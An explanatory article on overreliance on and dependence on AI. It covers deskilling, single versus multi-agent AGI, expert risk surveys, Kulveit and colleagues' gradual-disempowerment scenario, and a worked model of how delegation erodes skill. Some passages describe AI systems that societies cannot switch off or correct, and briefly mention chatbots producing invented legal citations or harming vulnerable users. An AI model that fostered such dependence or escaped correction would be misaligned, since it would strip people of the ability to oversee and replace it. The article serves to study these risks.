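# Overreliance on AI as a risk with one AGI or many: how dependence builds and how it could be reduced

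## What counts as relying too much on AI, and what is meant by one AGI or many?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means relying on an AI system more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in older automation, mainly in aircraft cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. A newer worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. People and institutions that hand their work to such systems may lose the ability to do it, check it or take it back. Some researchers consider this a hazard whether AGI comes as one system or many interacting ones.

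Concern about overreliance on AI covers both a mistake about a single case and a slow change in what an organisation can do, and either can occur without the other.

### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

Reliance is the use of a system's output or action in place of one's own. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that marks suspected tumours on chest scans and drafts a finding for a radiologist to sign. A radiologist who signs the draft without reading the scan herself is relying on the system. We can't judge whether this is good or bad without knowing how well the system reads scans of that kind.

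Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A radiologist with forty scans waiting may distrust the system and still sign off on its results, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect her reliance.

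Overreliance is usually defined to include both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision that the system should not make. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes both, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. *Unmitigated?* (2026), in its survey of large companies' responses to AI risk, quotes Microsoft's guidance for its Copilot assistant, which mentions only accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs.

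If overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, even the best available policy can count as overreliance. Suppose a hypothetical system misses 2 tumours in 100, a radiologist reading alone misses 5, and she has time for only one method. Following the system every time is the better policy, but she will sign off 2 missed tumours and, by this definition, overrely twice. Overreliance can instead be defined as relying on a system more than its record of reliability supports, for instance by signing its readings of children's scans when the hospital has tested it only on adults. This second definition suits very capable systems better, since even a system that deserves heavy use will sometimes be wrong. However, applying it requires knowing how reliable the system is, and a hospital often won't know.

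Underreliance is the opposite error. A radiologist who ignores correct warnings because relying on the system once embarrassed her also harms patients, so minimizing reliance is no safer a goal than maximizing it.

Dependence is a state in which a person or institution can no longer do without the system without unacceptable harm or disruption. Suppose that ten years later the same hospital has three radiologists instead of twelve, its trainees no longer read scans unaided, and its surgeons plan their day around findings that arrive within minutes. The system is accurate, auditors check it every year, and the doctors trust it about as much as its record deserves, so nobody is overrelying on it. But if the supplier suddenly withdraws the product, three radiologists cannot read all that week's scans, and the hospital cannot hire nine more within days. The hospital has lost its fallback capacity,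 meaning the people, skills, tools and procedures that could take over if an AI system failed or was switched off.

Overreliance can also occur without dependence. A radiologist in her first week with the system may sign everything it drafts and still be able to work well without it. Ibrahim and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They use "overreliance" for failures of judgement in particular instances and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning. They write that each can contribute to the other and each can arise alone. The definition leaves open whether dependence on a trustworthy system does any harm.

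*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the words differently. It surveyed 119 software practitioners about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It defines dependence as making a useful tool part of one's routine, which it calls "not inherently problematic" and usually reversible by deliberately changing habits. Most respondents described this mild dependence. Some turned to the model before the documentation or a colleague, but still checked its output. The survey was not designed to estimate how common any pattern is. Because it relied on self-reports, it also cannot show whether these practitioners could still do their jobs without the tool, which is the test of dependence in the stronger sense.

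*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, instead defines over-reliance as excessive delegation "at the expense of one's own capabilities". By that definition, the hospital with the accurate, well-audited system is overrelying. Because definitions differ, two studies can both report overreliance when one counted the AI errors people accepted and the other focused on lost ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists agreed definitions among the field's open questions.

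### Lost skills, skills never learned, and automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A radiologist who read fifty scans a day for twenty years and now signs reports drafted by AI may read scans less accurately than she once did. If the AI did her trainee's practice cases, he never learned to read scans, which is called failure to acquire skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who give tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction) may never build the foundational skills they need to step in when automation fails.

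Deskilling and failure to acquire skill call for different tests and probably different remedies. To detect deskilling, researchers compare the same person before and after a period of AI use. To detect failure to acquire skill, they compare trainees who learned with the AI to trainees who learned without it. A refresher course might restore skills that an older radiologist has lost, but a trainee who never acquired those skills has none to restore. Failure to acquire skill can also go unnoticed in an institution for years, as long as its older staff stay.

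Ibrahim and colleagues concede that calculators have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic, but argue that this is tolerable because the skill is narrow, the tool is highly reliable and errors usually do little harm. They fear broad deskilling in critical reasoning, writing and judgement, because language models are not yet reliably correct in these areas and people need the same abilities to evaluate everything else. AGI would be broad by definition, so the skills at risk would be broad too, but the objection about reliability might no longer hold.

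Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a system flags a harmless scar as a tumour, and the radiologist orders a biopsy although last year's scan on her desk shows the same scar. Psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the system raises no alarm and she misses a tumour that she would have found by looking. Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A hospital rule that allows ninety seconds per scan could lead a doctor with no such bias to sign off on the same results.

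Some people grow emotionally attached to chatbots as companions or confidants, and researchers sometimes call that dependence too. The dependence at issue with AGI is about whether people and institutions remain competent to do the work, check it and take it back from AI.

### One general system, or general capability spread over many

Most discussion of AGI has been about a single AGI, meaning one system that is generally capable on its own. In a hospital, that system would read the scans, write to the patients, schedule the operating theatres, check the prescriptions and answer the insurers. It would do the work of a law firm equally well.

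Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe another route. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report:

- Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
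- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends.
- Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. If the same division of labour covered enough kinds of work, the network as a whole could do what people do. Multi-agent AGI is general capability that arises in this way from many interacting agents. The paper's bar for AGI is any task that humans can routinely perform, which is higher than "most cognitive work", but the mechanism is the same in either case.

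General capability might arrive through a network of agents partly because AI skills are uneven, and agents with different tools and instructions fill one another's gaps. This argument weakens as single models improve. The economic argument is stronger. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and that specialised agents could keep a price advantage even if the leading models became much cheaper. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, then let agents find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will have few connections, and general capability will come later or not at all.

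AGI of this kind would be a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, and it might not arrive at a clear moment. A developer can test a single system before release. For a network, the paper proposes watching whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. Some members might be human. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow expert or physical tasks, the paper still counts the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. A hospital could reach that condition while still employing many people.

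The paper presents all this as a hypothesis about future large-scale networks, but smaller multi-agent systems already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one for reviewing research literature. A lead agent splits up the question, and specialised subagents work on the parts in parallel. Such systems can fail when agents coordinate poorly or conflict with each other, but the report found only limited evidence of these failures in deployed systems.

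Many copies of one general model fall between the two pictures. The essay *AGIs as collectives* points out that anyone who trains a single AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. Each copy is generally intelligent and can change roles, unlike the specialists in a patchwork. For the study of dependence, many copies run by one provider belong with single AGI because they share a supplier and any flaws the model has, even though they may do many different jobs.

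The boundary between one AGI and many is still blurry. One commenter on the essay doubted that the division is real, since many plausible systems would be a mixture. Tomašev and colleagues say the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model, which they consider an advantage because it reduces conflict among the agents. But sharing a model also makes common-cause failure possible, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. For example, a hospital that buys AI systems from eight suppliers may unknowingly depend on one model.

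### Two headings in the AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its domain for human-computer interaction covers dependence on AI in two subdomains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers users whose trust in or reliance on AI systems leads to emotional or material dependence, or to harm in critical situations. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and systems whose decisions diminish human control. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" among the possible results.

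The radiologist who signs a wrong reading falls under the first heading. The hospital that has handed over its diagnostic decisions and cannot take them back fits better under the second, though its material dependence also matches the first. The first heading also combines attachment to chatbots with misplaced reliance on a diagnosis, which are worth keeping apart. Risks from interacting agents have their own subdomain in another domain, and only 7% of the frameworks mention them.

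Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used these categories to survey 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran in repeated rounds, so the experts could see and respond to one another's reasons. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth of the 24 risks when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity, which only those with expertise in a given risk rated. They judged health care highly vulnerable to it. The severity ratings covered the five years to 2030, so they would barely reflect a loss of ability that builds up over a working generation.

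Only 4 of the 74 documents behind the repository took AGI as their subject. The available studies of people concern present AI, such as diagnostic aids, chatbots and coding assistants, or older automation, so any conclusion about AGI is an extrapolation from them. Results on deskilling may well apply to AGI, because people will still need practice to keep a skill, whatever machine replaces the practice. Results on how often people accept wrong answers are less likely to apply, because this depends heavily on how often the system gives them, and today's error rates are a poor guide to AGI's.

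## Why would dependence be dangerous if the AI works well?

The hospital with three radiologists instead of twelve had an accurate system, and its doctors trusted it about as much as they should. If that arrangement is dangerous, frequent mistakes by the AI can't be the reason. The usual argument is about what happens after something goes wrong, and it has four premises:

1. People delegate work to AI where the AI does it better.
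2. Skills that people stop using decay, and nobody passes them on.
3. People need those same skills to notice a system's errors, to refuse what it offers and to replace it.
4. Every system will at some time fail, become unavailable or serve ends that its users would reject.

Together, these premises imply that dependence can make an otherwise recoverable fault hard to recover from. A hospital with twelve practising radiologists might catch an AI error within a week and work around it within a month. A hospital with none might not notice the same error for years, and would have nobody to take over reading scans once it did.

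None of the premises depends on the number of systems, so people who make the argument apply it to both a single AGI and multi-agent AGI. Radiologists lose practice whether they hand their scans to one general system or to forty specialised agents. The number of systems could still affect how often faults happen and whether one system can stand in for another.

### How well each premise holds

Competition makes the premise about delegation plausible, at least at work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to rivals that let AI choose investments and suppliers. Companies also have a cost incentive to delegate. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the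 copy. Some companies may therefore delegate even where the AI does the work slightly worse. The premise is weaker for skills that people practise for enjoyment, which is common with chess but rare with reading chest scans. Millions of people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

Skills can disappear because people forget them or because nobody teaches them. How fast people forget varies with the skill, and there is still little evidence on AI's effect. Even if all twelve radiologists stay excellent until they retire, the hospital loses the skill within a working lifetime if they train no successors. Kulveit and colleagues add that training may stop before the AI is ready, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A medical student who expects machines to read scans in ten years has good reason to choose another specialty today, and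 a hospital that expects the same has good reason to cut its training posts. The resulting shortage of radiologists then makes the AI more necessary. If the forecast is wrong, the hospital will have too few radiologists and no AI that can replace them.

The weakest premise is that people need the old skills to notice errors, refuse output and replace a system. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook it, and a mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. Scan readings are harder to judge, because a missed tumour may not show itself for a year, and by then it may be unclear whether it was missed or is new. The old skill matters most where results come late or have several possible causes. A second AI system could check the first, but the hospital would then depend on both, and someone would have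 to decide what to do when their readings differ.

Refusing to use an AI system depends more on authority and alternatives than on skill. A hospital director may have the authority to switch off the system that reads scans, but she won't do so if no one else can read that day's scans. Replacing the system may not require radiologists either, since the hospital could buy a rival product if one exists. But it would still need some way to tell whether that product is better.

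A more defensible premise is that people need either the old skills or a working substitute for them, such as independent tests, good records of what happened to patients, or a second supplier. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because institutions have to maintain the substitutes too, and managers have little reason to pay for them when a system has run well for years.

A substantial chance that an AI system will eventually fail its users is enough to make dependence on it dangerous, even if failure is not certain. Suppose each year there is a probability *p* that the supplier goes bankrupt, a government bans the product or a hidden fault forces a hospital to stop using it. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is only 1%, the chance over fifty years is about 40%. A system can also serve the wrong ends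 without breaking down, for example if its supplier quietly adjusts it to recommend the treatments an insurer prefers.

A more reliable system can even increase the expected disruption. Suppose a hospital's older AI system has a 10% chance of a serious outage each year, and the hospital's practising doctors need two weeks to restore normal service. The expected disruption is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 weeks a year. The newer system has only a 1% chance of an outage, but the hospital has stopped training radiologists and would need two years (104 weeks) to recover. The expected disruption is then 0.01 × 104, or about one week a year, which is five times as much. These numbers are invented, and the benefit to patients whom the better system saves could easily outweigh the extra disruption.

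Applying the argument to AGI is an extrapolation. Today a hospital that loses its AI system can borrow doctors from hospitals that never bought it, and a worker whose task disappears can often move to related skilled work. If AI did most cognitive work everywhere, both options might be gone.

### Calculators, notebooks and specialists

People have lost skills to tools before, usually without disaster. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Readers today probably do memorise less than oral poets did, and hardly anyone regrets it. Calculators reduced people's skill at mental arithmetic, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider a tolerable loss.

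Kulveit and colleagues argue that a calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate and interprets the answer. AI systems can increasingly do those tasks too. Earlier machines moved people into more complex work, but AI may also compete with them for that work.

Recovery is also much easier with the older tools. A shopkeeper whose calculator breaks can buy another the same afternoon, and a publisher can't rewrite the books already on a library's shelves. The precedents show that losing a skill isn't harmful in itself, but they are weak evidence about a tool that covers most skills at once and remains under someone else's control.

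One philosophical objection is that the skill is not lost at all. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. By the same reasoning, a radiologist and her AI system might have the skill together, and testing her without the system would be as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

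This is a good reason not to treat unaided performance as the only measure of competence. But the case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind rests partly on the fact that he always has it with him, and Clark and Chalmers also mention that he endorsed its contents when he wrote them down. A commercial AI system differs on both points, because the supplier can change or withdraw it overnight and the radiologist never reviewed most of what it learned. If the system really were part of her mind, losing it would resemble a brain injury, so it would matter even more who can take it away.

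A harder objection to answer is that once a machine is reliable enough, the old skill may not be worth maintaining. Nobody trains weavers in case all the power looms stop. Keeping radiologists in practice costs money, and if they miss more tumours than the AI does, letting them practise on real patients may also lead to deaths. It is sensible to let a skill go when serious faults are very rare and recovery is easy.

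It is hard to know that serious faults are very rare. A hospital can count an AI's errors on individual scans because it reads thousands of them, but it can't do the same for a supplier's bankruptcy, sabotage or a hidden flaw in a new version. Ten years without a serious failure is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26% a year. The supplier could also triple its price, however accurate the AI is.

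Dependence on AI could be another form of the division of labour, since nearly everyone already depends on the skills of strangers. Most people can't grow their own food or set a broken bone, and we don't usually call them enfeebled. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a cup of coffee takes the labour of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, none of whom could supply it alone.

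One difference is that many people still know how to set bones and can teach others, whereas if AI took over the work entirely, there might be nobody left who knew how. Another is that dependence between people is mutual. The surgeon needs someone to repair her roof and the roofer may need surgery one day, so each has a reason to keep the other reasonably content. The main question behind gradual disempowerment is whether anything similar would hold between people and a largely automated economy.

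### From enfeeblement to gradual disempowerment

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the word "enfeeblement" for what could happen to people who delegate nearly everything to AI. It describes a gradual slide in which AI makes the world faster and more complicated, so people need still more AI to cope. With few reasons left to learn, people lose their understanding of how their own civilisation works and can no longer run it. The paper compares them to the spaceship passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who have let machines do everything for them. This version adds a feedback loop to the four premises, but it is a scenario, with no estimate of how far or how fast the slide would go.

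Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, which gives everyone some influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Because this second source of influence has never been absent, people easily overlook it. The paper traces how it could disappear:

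- AI replaces human labour. Labour has received about 60% of the income of the United States for over a century, and much of that money would now go elsewhere.
- Households have less to spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so production would follow human wants less closely. Strikes and boycotts would lose their force.
- Governments collect their taxes from AI profits and use AI in their offices, courts and armies. They have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, and fewer human officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.
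- Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI, so that each loss of influence makes the next one easier.
- People can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, and economic growth could hide the change. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activities outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without a malfunction or a plot, because every AI system could do what its operator asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

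Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment are different problems, though they are often discussed together. People are enfeebled when they can't manage without AI, and disempowered when the institutions they live under no longer need them. A country's radiologists could all be excellent, for example, but if nobody needed to employ them, they would be disempowered without being enfeebled. Preserving human skills would therefore address only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It would still help, because people who have lost their skills can't threaten to withhold their labour.

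Critics of the thesis can point out that people would still own companies and vote. Shareholders could direct the profits from AI towards things they want, and governments could tax those profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this might keep people prosperous, but argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They cite "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. That evidence is mixed, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive, at least for some decades, after a state loses the dependence on its citizens that helped create them.

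According to the paper, noticing the drift wouldn't be enough to stop it, even with capable AI advisers to warn people, because any company or country that holds back alone will fall behind the others. The thesis therefore depends on companies and countries failing to coordinate. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit technologies that each of them wanted, as they did with biological weapons, although AI has far more commercial uses.

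The thesis is hard to test early. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't count against the thesis. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. It also concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

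### How experts rated the danger

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed evidence of how seriously AI experts take these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds and can revise their answers. The participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. Among them, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of human agency and autonomy.

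For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and again for one in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

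Overreliance ranked twentieth of 24 risks by severity, but even the lower-ranked risks received high probabilities. With cost-effective efforts in place, the average expert gave each risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and overreliance and loss of agency were both between 5% and 10%. Without such efforts, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%.

These figures are better read as a measure of concern than as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts had no track record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given far lower estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the threshold for a catastrophe was much higher, at about 800 million deaths.

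The experts also had different harms in mind. One pointed to lawyers who filed AI-written briefs with invented citations, which could easily cost $10,000 a case. Another, rating loss of agency, mentioned suicides linked to chatbots that people used for emotional support. A third put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with mitigation, and named gradual disempowerment. An average of such answers doesn't show how likely the experts thought any one of these harms was.

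The severity scale also had no category for lost ability, the harm at issue here. Its ten kinds of damage included deaths, financial loss, breaches of privacy and harm to democratic norms. If members of a profession forgot how to do their work, the loss would have counted only if it caused one of the listed harms. Given this omission and the five-year horizon, a low severity score is compatible with the four-premise argument.

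Some of the experts' written comments come close to that argument. One wrote that overreliance "evolves silently", reinforces itself and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another had the same worry about multi-agent AGI, and feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't "just turn it off" and look for the fault. A third thought the other experts were underestimating the danger because current systems are nearly accurate. This expert wrote that people gradually stop being suspicious of these systems and end up trusting them for everything, although the systems can still make very large errors.

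## How does dependence build up in one person?

People can come to depend on an AI system without deciding to. Suppose a trainee radiologist sends some of her chest scans to an AI system and reads the rest herself. The system reads scans better than she does, so she starts sending it more. With less practice, her own reading improves more slowly or gets worse, and the system becomes the better choice for even more scans. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) calls this loop "practice–capability feedback".

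The loop can also reduce dependence, because a trainee who practises enough may become better than the system and stop using it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model to work out which trainees become dependent and which stop using the system. They did not fit the model to data on real people.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

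The model follows one person who does many similar tasks and gets feedback on the results. Her skill and the share of work she delegates change over time, while the other three quantities stay fixed:

- θ (theta) is her skill when she works alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.
- *p* is the share of tasks she delegates to the AI, also from 0 to 1.
- θₐ is the AI's skill, on the same scale as hers.
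- Δ (delta) is the decay rate, which sets how strongly delegation wears away her skill compared with how strongly practice builds it.
- κ (kappa) is the adjustment speed, which sets how quickly she changes the share she delegates when one way of working gives better results.

Her skill changes at the rate

θ′ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

The term (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) inside the square brackets represents her learning. She learns only from the scans she reads herself, and she learns more when her skill is lower because she has more mistakes to learn from. The term Δ*p*θ represents her loss of skill, which grows with the share she delegates and the amount of skill she has to lose. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change near 0 and 1 and keeps her skill between them. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor to suit the mathematics and don't claim that human learning has exactly this form.

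The share she delegates changes at the rate

*p*′ = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The term in square brackets is her expected loss minus the system's. Loss measures how bad the work is and equals the square of the distance from perfect skill. If her skill is 0.4, her loss is 0.6², or 0.36. A system with skill 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so she delegates more. If she overtakes the system, the difference becomes negative and she delegates less. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

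The second equation has no term for the future, so she responds to how good the work has been and ignores the practice she is giving up.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, unpractised skill decays towards a default level, which they set at zero to simplify the mathematics. A skill at or near zero therefore represents roughly what a person could do with no practice, which may be more than nothing.

### A fixed share compared with a share that responds to results

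Suppose first that the hospital sets the share. Every trainee sends 30% of her scans to the system, whatever the results. Her skill then settles where learning and decay balance:

θ = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With *p* = 0.3 and Δ = 2, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Any trainee who starts with some skill ends up there, whether beginner or expert. With *p* = 0.6 she would settle at 0.25, and with no AI she would eventually reach 1. Delegation therefore reduces her skill even under a fixed rule, but the loss doesn't lead her to delegate more.

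If she changes the share she delegates in response to results, there are two stable end states. She ends up either in a high-skill state, where she has perfect skill and delegates nothing, or in a low-skill state, where her skill has fallen to zero and she delegates everything. Which one she reaches depends on her skill and the share she delegates at the start.

Between the end states lies a balance point that mathematicians call a saddle. There her skill equals the AI's, so she has no reason to change the share, and that share is just enough to hold her skill where it is. Its position is

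θ = θₐ, *p* = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

For θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, she would delegate one third of her scans. This balance is unstable, and almost any small disturbance moves her towards one of the two end states.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve through the saddle point separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. The curve never falls as skill rises, so a skilled person can delegate at least as much as a beginner and still end up highly skilled. Even modest delegation can lead a beginner to low skill, and heavy enough delegation can do the same to an expert.

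### A worked case: short-term gain and long-term loss

Take a trainee with skill 0.4 who sends 30% of her scans to a system with skill 0.5. Let κ = 3 and Δ = 2. For the first step, the equations give

θ′ = 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043

*p*′ = 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069

If we add these changes to the starting values, her skill becomes 0.443 and she delegates 36.9% of her scans. Repeating the calculation gives the figures below. The last two columns show the same trainee if she had never used AI. The real model changes continuously, so these steps are crude, but they show the pattern.

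| Step | Skill, using AI | Share delegated | Loss, using AI | Skill, never using AI | Loss, never using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.369 | 0.288 | 0.544 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.411 | 0.282 | 0.657 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.450 | 0.286 | 0.734 | 0.071 |

At first the AI helps, and her work has a loss of 0.327, compared with 0.360 if she did everything alone. Her skill also rises for two steps, though more slowly than it would have without AI. By the third step she delegates so much that decay outweighs learning, and her skill falls. The AI is still better than she is, so she keeps delegating more. After two more steps, her skill is about 0.39 and the share she delegates is about 57%.

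The trainee may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Her results are better than when she started, and each time she compares herself with the system, it does better. She can't see how skilled she would have become if she had kept practising. If the hospital had held her at 30%, her skill would have settled at 0.54, slightly above the system's.

Huang and Vishnoi prove a general form of this result. If a person starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates anything to it, then after some point her work is always worse than it would have been without AI. The difference shrinks towards zero in the high-skill case, where delegating only delays her progress, but it is permanent in the low-skill case. The trainee's loss would approach the system's 0.25, whereas without AI it would approach zero.

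A small change at the start can reverse the outcome. Suppose the trainee begins with the same skill, 0.4, but delegates 20%. Over the next three steps her skill rises to 0.477, 0.514 and 0.535, while the share she delegates goes to 25.3%, 26.6% and 25.8%. By the third step she has overtaken the system and started to use it less. An approximation in Huang and Vishnoi's paper puts the boundary between the two outcomes at a share of roughly 24% for skill 0.4, so the two trainees start on opposite sides of it.

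Under the same approximation, a person whose skill has dropped to 0.1 recovers only if she cuts the delegated share to about 1%. She has to give up the system almost completely when she does her worst work without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes lost skill as a barrier to leaving AI that grows the longer people have used it. In the paper's model, people copy colleagues who do better. A temporary rise in the benefit of AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave them relying on it after the benefit has returned to its old level.

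Faster skill decay always moves Huang and Vishnoi's boundary towards lower delegation, so more starting points lead to low skill. Responding quickly to results puts a person at greater risk if she is less skilled than the AI, because she hands over work before she has learned to do it, but makes her safer if she is more skilled, because she drops the inferior system sooner.

### Why better AI can leave more people with low skill

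Suppose the hospital buys a better system, with skill 0.8 instead of 0.5. The saddle moves from a share of one third to one ninth, since 0.2/(0.2 + 2 × 0.8) = 1/9. The trainee who delegated 20% and overtook the old system ends up with low skill under the new one. The boundary never falls as skill rises, so at her skill of 0.4 it is at most one ninth, its value at skill 0.8, and her 20% is above that.

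Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. Raising the AI's skill never moves the boundary up, and it enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill. One reason is that the trainee must become much better before her own work beats the system's. Another is that she starts further behind, so she hands over scans faster and has less chance to catch up.

Better AI can also hide the problem for longer. The short-term gain must end, at the latest, when the trainee would have matched the system's skill if they had worked without it. Under the skill equation, a trainee who starts at 0.4 and never delegates takes about 0.7 units of time to match a system with skill 0.5, 5.1 units for skill 0.8, and 21.7 units for skill 0.95. The model's time units have no specified real-world length.

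*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling the practice workers get when AI fails. In its model, a worker loses skill when the firm leaves a task to a working AI, and gains skill by staying involved, partly because she must take over when the AI fails. If the AI rarely fails, she gets little practice. Setting the model's gains equal to its losses shows how involved she must be to maintain her skill. If learning and erosion are equally fast, she must stay involved in about 67% of the work when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. A firm that buys a very reliable AI is unlikely to keep its workers that involved.

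Applying Huang and Vishnoi's result to AGI is an extrapolation, and only part of it carries over. They assume that anyone could reach perfect skill through practice, so a person working alone would eventually outperform any imperfect AI. That could be roughly true when a chatbot helps with school mathematics. But if an AGI read scans better than any human ever could, a trainee would never overtake it and would have no performance-based reason to stop delegating. In their model, if the AI is perfect, everyone who delegates at all ends up with low skill.

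But her patients would then get better readings than she could ever have given them. Performance would no longer fall in the long term, and the remaining harm would be that she could not fall back on her own skill if the AI were unavailable. For AGI, the model therefore supports more strongly the claim that people would lose unused skills than the claim that work would get worse.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

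Huang and Vishnoi proved their theorems only for the main version of the model, in which the AI's skill stays constant. They tried eight variants and found two competing outcomes in all of them, although some of the support comes only from simulations.

Several variants change the AI's performance or how people see it. An AI that is excellent at some scans and poor at others has the same effect as one with constant skill and the same average loss. More people end up with low skill when they overestimate the AI, and fewer do when they underestimate it. Overestimation is plausible, since *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that AI help can make tasks feel shorter by reducing the effort they take. If people make random errors when comparing their own work with the AI's, the boundary between the two outcomes blurs, but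 both still occur.

If the AI improves over time, the boundary moves while the person is still learning. A trainee who was heading for high skill may end up on the wrong side of it without changing her habits. This variant is closer to present conditions than the main one, but Huang and Vishnoi analyse it by treating the AI's skill at each moment as permanent, and they support the analysis with simulations.

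A more hopeful variant lets people learn from the AI's output. A trainee might study the system's reading of each scan and pick up some of its skill. With β (beta) as the strength of this learning, skill in the low state no longer falls to zero. It settles at

θ = βθₐ / (β + Δ)

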